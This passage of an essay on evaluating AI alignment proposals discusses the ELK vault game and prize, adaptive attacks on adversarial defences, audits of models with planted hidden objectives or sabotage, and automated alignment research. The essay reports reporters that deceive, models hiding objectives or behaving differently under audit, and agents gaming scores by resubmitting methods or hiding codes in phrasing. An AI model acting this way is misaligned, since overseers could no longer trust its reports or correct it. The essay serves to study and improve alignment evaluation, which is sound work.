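and both reporters get a perfect score. If people label even one example wrongly, the human simulator scores better. Once the system finds a way to fool the camera, h(x) and t(x) differ, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

In the second round, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the examples with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An ordinary observer may think of only three of the others, so a reporter that imitates ordinary observers now gets some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a tireless observer who checks all hundred. This reporter passes the training but fails when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people more.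 The breaker answers that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that ends with people understanding it, so the system may still contain knowledge that people lack.

The breaker has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong, but doesn't have to show that the case is likely. Christiano and colleagues set this strict standard because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

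Cryptographers also reject a design after one successful attack, but they can usually check that the attack works. A breaker's counterexample shows only that a method could fail. Someone who shares Pope's doubts about such arguments can reasonably ask whether real training would ever produce a human simulator, and playing the game can't settle that. Still, the game makes proposals easy to criticize and shows which assumption the builder should remove next.

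### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for new training methods that could solve the reporter problem. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") required entries to deal with any counterexample the centre had already posted. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges first evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end they had received 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, they awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

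A prize did not mean that a proposal worked. The judges gave one to a proposal that they thought dealt with every counterexample listed so far, and then described a new counterexample. In the example behind one winning proposal, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched diamond. He takes one second on the first attempt and half as long each time after that. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second, so the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses the movement. A direct translator would say much the same about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state hardly changes.

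The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answer would also have to change abruptly. The penalty might then favour the human simulator.

The judges were pleased with the quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most explored approaches the centre had already considered, and the judges said they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Sixteen people or teams won prizes for versions of one idea, which was to reward a reporter for answers that are useful to another AI. This could mean that there are few promising approaches, or that the entrants thought alike because they had all read the same long report, with the same worked examples, just before entering. As with SIKE, many attempts by people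 with similar preparation are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts.

The Alignment Research Center also admitted that its judging standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. An outsider can't run a program to check whether a counterexample defeats a proposal, so entrants had to rely on the judges more than someone who breaks a cipher does.

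### Why a test must fit the defence

When a working system exists, researchers can attack it, but a badly chosen attack can make a weak defence look strong. The clearest lessons come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool an image classifier. To make one, an attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases it:

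new image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error),

where ε is a small number and the gradient lists the effect of each pixel.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Pixels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so an attacker who tries tiny changes sees no effect. The gradient is zero, and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and it may be no harder to fool, because a change from 100 to 113 still reaches it as a change from 96 to 128.

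In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. When a defence included a step like rounding, they calculated how to alter the image as if that step were not there, then tested the altered image against the full defence.

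Researchers began to expect designers to test defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to testing. But designers didn't always try good adaptive attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that they could defeat thirteen more published defences, although the designers had attempted such attacks. Those attempts proved little, as Schneier's law would suggest, and no standard set of attacks can replace someone who studies how a particular defence might fail. In 2025 another group reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the language-model defences it examined, including many that had seemed almost perfect in their designers' tests.

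### Finding a fault that somebody planted

People who attack an image classifier can tell when they have succeeded, but people who inspect a language model for hidden aims usually don't know whether there are any to find. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or the inspection may have been poor. One way to test how well an inspection works is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

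For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

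Human auditors can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but automated auditors can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent had solved the same exercise in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42 per cent when another program combined the findings of many agents. Anthropic had used the exercise while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

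To find out how far such results depend on the fault, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training models not to admit to it, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. How the models had been trained mattered about as much. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, so an auditor tested on only the easiest kind would look more than twice as good as one tested on only the hardest.

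A human auditor did better on a simpler task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. Using reports and transcripts from an automated auditor, one researcher correctly classified all five within a two-hour limit. Coin flips would achieve this once in 32 tries. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

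With these figures we can estimate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that one model in ten has a hidden objective, that an audit finds it 42 per cent of the time, and that there are no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden objective is

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6 per cent.

If real objectives were harder to find than the planted one, and the audit caught only one in ten, the chance would still be about 9 per cent, so we would have learned almost nothing from the audit.

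Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, because planted faults can't show how often auditors find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so faults that develop gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. People also have to think of a fault before they can plant it, so the exercise can't measure how well auditors would find a kind of fault that nobody has imagined.

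A model might also behave differently if it could tell an audit from real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. Their measure of how well its test conversations passed for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated on tasks about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of cheating. However, the improved conversations were still often easy to tell from real ones.

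### Automated and human proposals compared

A chosen failure can also be used to compare proposals for fixing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public tests already measure. They include deception, caving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model, for up to 48 hours:

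1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It then wrote a short paper describing a new training method, before seeing how well the method worked.
2. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. It disqualified the method if the model had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.
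5. The agent saw the score and tried again.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The program combined these shares across tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give about 0.49, but if any share is zero, the result is zero too. An agent therefore couldn't win by improving on one test and ignoring another.

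For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues ran every idea three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen.

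The human researchers could not try their ideas out and revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem the same afternoon. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck alone made their scores vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best would still appear about 8 points better than it was.

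Another part of the study tested the value of human ideas more fairly. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. For deception, the best human idea and the best automated method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. In that case, at least, the agents' advantage seems to have come from refining an idea that people also had.

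Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported was among the 39. However, the same kind of model did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed tricks it would not recognise as cheating.

The agents could make progress because somebody had already noticed each failure and built tests for it. Without such tests, they would have had no score to improve. Even for known failures, the tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. In a later trial, a different agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and raised its alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released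 model's 72 per cent. But the agent had spent 60 hours improving its results on the same kind of audit that produced the score, while the released model's training had wider aims.

### Screening machine-written proposals

Outsiders' proposals are rarely tested this way. Many first appear on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site where only members can post directly. The Alignment Forum screens authors before they post, much as arXiv does when it asks newcomers for an endorsement. LessWrong is open to far more people, and anyone with a language model can now write a long proposal in minutes.

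LessWrong first responded, in 2025, by making authors do some of the checking. It told people who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. At that rate, a 3,000-word proposal would take at least an hour, about as long as a curl maintainer might spend on a false report. Authors could also put machine-written text in a section that readers had to open.

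The site later made the rule stricter. Authors now have to put a language model's output in marked blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on a detector, even from established users. The related Effective Altruism Forum chose a milder penalty, announcing in July that it would try labelling posts automatically by their detector score (EA Forum, 2026). It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it needlessly and others understated how much AI had written.

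These rules screen proposals by how they were written, which is at best a clue to whether they are sound. A commenter on LessWrong asked why the site should refuse a machine-written post that passes every quality check. Another replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge a machine's output well either, and that the machine-written posts the site receives are much worse on average. Chen and colleagues' results support the first commenter to some extent, since their agents wrote up methods that worked. But a program could score those methods within an hour, while a person is usually needed to find the flaw in a forum post's argument. Until more proposals come with something a reader can run, forums have good reason to ask authors to vouch for what they post.

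Detectors make mistakes, so it still matters whether a flagged post is labeled or rejected. People can still read a labeled post, but rejection may hide a sound idea by someone who used a language model only to improve their English.

### The case for partial ideas

Screens and counterexamples both favour finished work. Adam Shimi of Conjecture, an alignment company, argued in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) that the field should also value proposals that fail in useful ways. He would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought researchers were making progress because they learned more about the problem from their failed attempts.

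The vault game gives some support to this view. Labels from a better-informed operator don't solve the problem, but the attempt shows that any reporter trained on human judgement may learn to imitate the best available human judge. Merkle's puzzles gave too small an advantage over an eavesdropper, but they showed that two strangers could agree on a key in public. The ELK contest paid for partial ideas, and the centre spent $250,000 on 32 proposals that it believed could all fail in the worst case. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the EA Forum, recommended the contest to newcomers because they only had to make one move and counter-move, and could ask naive questions about the rules.

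Any failure can be called productive afterwards, so this argument could excuse any bad proposal. The centre's prize rule suggests that a mistake is productive if critics need a new argument to refute it. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters for being useful to another AI, but a reporter could defeat the simplest versions by hiding a code in its phrasing. Those versions received at most an honourable mention. Entrants who closed off that trick won full prizes, because the judges could defeat their versions only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world. The amateur who kept patching his cipher would not have met this standard, since one cryptographer already had three attacks ready. A productive mistake deserves more study, but it does not justify deploying the proposal.

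### A checklist for judging an alignment proposal

- What exactly does the author claim, for which AI systems, and what would count as a failure?
- Can anyone describe a system that would pass the proposed training and still fail? Has the author seriously tried?
- Does the proposal deal with the published counterexamples to similar ideas?
- If people have tested it, did they know how it works and design their attacks against it?
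- Did somebody plant or choose the failures in the test, and how might natural ones differ?
- How many attempts lie behind the best result, and does it hold up on a test that nobody used to select it?
- If the method failed in use, would anyone notice in time to repair it?
- If the idea is wrong, what would researchers learn by showing why?
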